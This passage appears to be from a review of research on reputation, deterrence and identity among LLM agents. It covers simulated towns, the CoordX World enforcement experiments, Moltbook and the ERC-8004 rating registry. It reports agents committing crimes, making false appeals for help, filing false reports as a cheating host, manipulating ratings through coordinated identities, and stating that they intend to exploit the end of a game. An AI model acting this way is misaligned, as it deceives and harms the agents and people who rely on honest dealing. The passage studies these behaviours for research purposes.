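| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 | 7 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected to keep themselves alive. Claude's town was the most orderly, yet its agents made the largest number of false appeals for help. The Grok agents made them at about the same daily rate while they were alive. Each row describes one run, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had similar results.

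In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper attributes to individual agents. One of them, Mira, later cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, down from 4.6% in their own town, while the rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adopt the norms of those around them. The evidence is thin, because Claude's increase consists of three acts by one agent. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, so the fall in Grok's rate may partly reflect their roles.

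The agents could have given credits to good neighbours and refused them to bad ones. But the study's economic measures cover how many credits changed hands and how equally agents shared them, not whether helpful agents received more. The towns therefore show how much models differ in their behaviour under unenforced rules, but they are not evidence of indirect reciprocity.

### Reports, proof and sanctions

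In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built CoordX World, their own version of the town, to find out what happens when someone enforces the rules. It had 39 tools and ten agents, all running on a newer Grok model. Runs lasted two or three simulated days.

They first tested whether a reliable record was enough. When the program signed and stored every action but nobody used the record, agents committed an average of 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 when there was no record. The difference is not clear, because each condition had three runs and the number of crimes per run ranged from 0 to 33. When the program used the record to refuse criminal actions before they took effect, there were no crimes. This agrees with the advantage of prevention over punishment in Ng and Shen's market, but it was certain to happen if the program worked.

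The deterrence experiments are more informative about the agents. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the program punished the offender if it accepted the report as proven. At first, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they reported few. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then let them report from anywhere.

| Reports from anywhere, five runs each | Witnesses only | Signed record |
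|---|---:|---:|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

The experiment's design largely determined the difference in proof. The program accepted each witness report with a probability taken from Australian police statistics, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. With the signed record, it accepted every report that matched a crime. The experiment tested how agents would respond to more certain proof, and one agent responded differently from the rest.

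An agent called Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a drawback. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the witness condition and 11 in the signed-record condition. More certain proof may have deterred them, but the prompts also differed. Agents in the signed-record condition were told that a reported crime was always proven, while those in the witness condition were told only that it might be.

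The sanctions may also have been too weak. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly calculated that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 units of influence, which raised its pay for work, and that a proven report took away 210. Intimidation therefore increased an agent's influence on average unless the chance of a proven report exceeded 38%. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the chance would have been below that threshold even if every report had been proven. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them, which gave witnesses a reason to stay silent.

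In a final experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town. When the host was honest, it prevented all crime. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and rejected all 42 complaints. It also filed 55 false reports against other organisations' agents and accepted every one. When the organisations instead checked a shared record independently, the same cheating achieved nothing. The agents did not adapt to the dishonest host. They kept filing complaints, and none proposed removing any of the host's agents.

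These results come from one model and a population with one dominant offender. Two of the three researchers designed the record system they tested, and all three designed the rules that ran on it, though they registered their plans in advance and reported every run. The experiments test deterrence rather than indirect reciprocity, because the researchers measured how offenders responded to an official sanction, not whether other agents stopped helping Anchor. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that a reputation had little time to form in such short runs.

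### When a new name costs little

Reputation can discourage defection only if the defector has to keep its name. Zhu and colleagues' agents could not change their names during the game. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when players can change names whenever they like.

Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, and agents give on one turn and receive on the next. Donors always help recipients with good records and refuse those with bad ones. An agent can refuse to help, then take a new name for 0.1 units. The table shows its payoff over two turns.

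| What the agent does | If donors help all newcomers | If donors refuse 30% of newcomers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helps and keeps its name | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Refuses and keeps its name | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refuses and takes a new name | 4.9 | 3.4 |

If donors give to newcomers, an agent that changes its name to escape a bad record earns more than an honest agent and can repeat this indefinitely. This works even if the records are complete, accurate and visible to everyone, because the bad record stays with the old name.

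Distrusting newcomers solves this problem. If donors refuse a share d of newcomers and a new name costs k, helping is the better choice when db + k > c. If new names are free, donors must refuse more than 20% of newcomers. The condition (g − h)b > c applies here too, because a defector can always become a newcomer, so h can't be lower than the rate at which donors help newcomers. The community must also excuse donors for refusing newcomers, or those donors would lose their own good names.

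This protection also hurts honest newcomers. In the example, one that arrives needing help loses 1.5 units on average. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues", and proved that it is close to the best that a large population can do if names are free and players sometimes make mistakes. In their game, full cooperation gives each player 1 per round. If a fraction α of players leave and are replaced each round, paying dues reduces the average to about 1 − α/(2 − α). That is 0.95 when a tenth of the players change each round and 0.89 when a fifth do, so distrust lowers the average more when turnover is high.

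In one of their proofs, Zhu and colleagues used the threat that everyone will stop cooperating after a single defection. That threat would also deter players from changing names, without the need for dues, but it is just as fragile here. Entry fees avoid this fragility, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out.

### Copies, restarts and new models

Friedman and Resnick analysed the case in which an agent restarts under a new name. An owner can also run many copies of an agent under separate names, so that if one copy cheats and gets a bad record, the others keep their good ones. If all the copies share a name, one copy's misconduct harms them all, which gives the owner a stronger reason to prevent it.

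An owner can also keep an agent's name but replace the model behind it, so that the record describes a model that no longer makes the decisions. In the simulated towns, the agent with the role of risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. A good record earned with one model may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will behave. Resetting the record after every change of model would fix this, but it would put honest owners at a newcomer's disadvantage each time they upgraded.

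Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse when an owner would profit from using an agent's good reputation to commit fraud. In their model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose. But others also entrust it with more, so it can take more in a single fraud. Reputation deters fraud only if the lost future business and the cost of starting again outweigh that gain. Starting again can be expensive even if a new name is free, because the agent must rebuild its record before customers return.

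An agent that abandons its name also creates a last round under that name, and it can choose when that round comes. In a simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), where only reputation restrained sellers, all the sellers said when asked about their plans that they intended to exploit the end of the game. This finding concerns only what they intended, but it is what reasoning backward from the last round predicts.

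### What happens on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment, vote and earn "karma", a score based on other agents' reactions. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments for signs that agents enforce norms. They used keywords to identify posts that told others to do something and comments that warned against it. About 18% of posts contained instructions, and these attracted a higher proportion of warnings than other posts.

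This is weak evidence of enforcement. A post containing instructions gives readers more to warn about, and the keywords included common words such as "do" and "use". The data do not show whether anyone followed the instructions, whether the posters behaved differently after a warning, or whether others treated them differently.

Manik and Wang also assumed that AI agents had written everything on the site. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that people often intervened. The software behind most agents runs them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person prompted it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. The rest were unclear. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments. Li also cites security researchers who traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000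 human accounts. Even agents that post on schedule follow their owners' instructions. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

Direct reciprocity was rare among the accounts that looked autonomous. When one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never returned the comment. Li puts the rate at 23 times lower than in human social networks. This does not show whether agents reward those who help third parties.

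Karma may measure an agent's popularity rather than the quality of its contributions. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and interpreted this as trust in agents with a good record. But *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 active agents and found practically no correlation (0.02) between the comments' quality and the agent's karma. Popularity could explain both results, because agents with many followers have a larger audience to vote for them regardless of the quality of their contributions.

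### A public registry of reputations

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

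| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

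Most of the registered identities were placeholders, and hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any payment of the kind the agents normally accept. Reviewers also used incompatible scales. Some entered scores out of 5 or 100, and others entered revenue in dollars.

Manipulating a score cost almost nothing. Among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one more perfect rating to raise its average above 90. The fee for submitting a rating was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of the manipulation there.

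Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. This pattern suggests a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares such attacks to hiring people to write fake product reviews. A shared source of funds does not prove a shared owner, so the figures may include some independent reviewers. But the finding that the ratings lack evidence does not depend on this method.

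Each identity in the registry is also a token that its owner can transfer. Ratings stay attached to the identity, so someone could buy a good record. A public ledger can make every rating visible and permanent without showing who wrote it, whether it is true or who now controls the agent.

### The missing field test

No one seems to have published a field test of indirect reciprocity among language-model agents. Xiong and colleagues studied the scores, but not whether agents relied on them when deciding whom to help. Studies of real marketplaces have so far examined other questions, such as bargaining. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees for a week and closed 186 deals. People represented by stronger models got better deals, and those with weaker agents didn't notice.

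Researchers could adapt Van Apeldoorn and Schram's field experiment with people to a network of agents, using requests that require the helper to give something up for no immediate return. They would also need to know whether a model or a person made each decision, and to check whether the extra help was worth more than what it took to build a good record. Even telling models' decisions from people's would be difficult on a site like Moltbook.

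### Proposals for lasting identities

Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person only one certified identifier for each community. A cryptographic blind signature would let the intermediary certify the identifier without learning whose it was. Members could stay anonymous but could not return under a second certified name. Others would refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacked a certified identifier, so honest newcomers who had one would not have to accept poor treatment until they earned trust.

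If the intermediary issued identifiers to owners of AI agents, all of an owner's copies in one community would share a reputation, and restarting an agent would not erase it. Owners could still change the model behind an identifier, or borrow other people's identities to obtain more certificates. The approach also needs a reliable way to tell people apart.

Chan and colleagues, as summarised by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, propose shared infrastructure outside any one agent, including systems for establishing identity, making commitments, reporting incidents and reversing harmful actions. Xiong and colleagues suggest narrower changes to ERC-8004. Each rating would use a standard scale and refer to a verifiable payment or task. The registry would summarise ratings with a median or another average that one extreme value can't dominate. It would also limit the influence of reviewers funded from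 the same source.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the influence of fake identities through a network of trust. Honest agents extend a limited amount of trust to others. An attacker can create any number of identities in its own part of the network, but this does not increase the total trust that honest agents have extended to that part. To gain more influence, the attacker would have to win more trust from honest agents.

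Gatta and colleagues consider requiring agents to deposit a stake that they lose if they cheat. In the donation game with c = 1, losing a stake worth more than 1 would make refusing to donate unprofitable, even if the agent could change its name for free. But stakes also make honest business more expensive and may change how much effort agents put into their work. Someone must also establish that an agent cheated before taking its stake, and a dishonest judge could take stakes from innocent agents, as the cheating host in CoordX World punished innocent agents.
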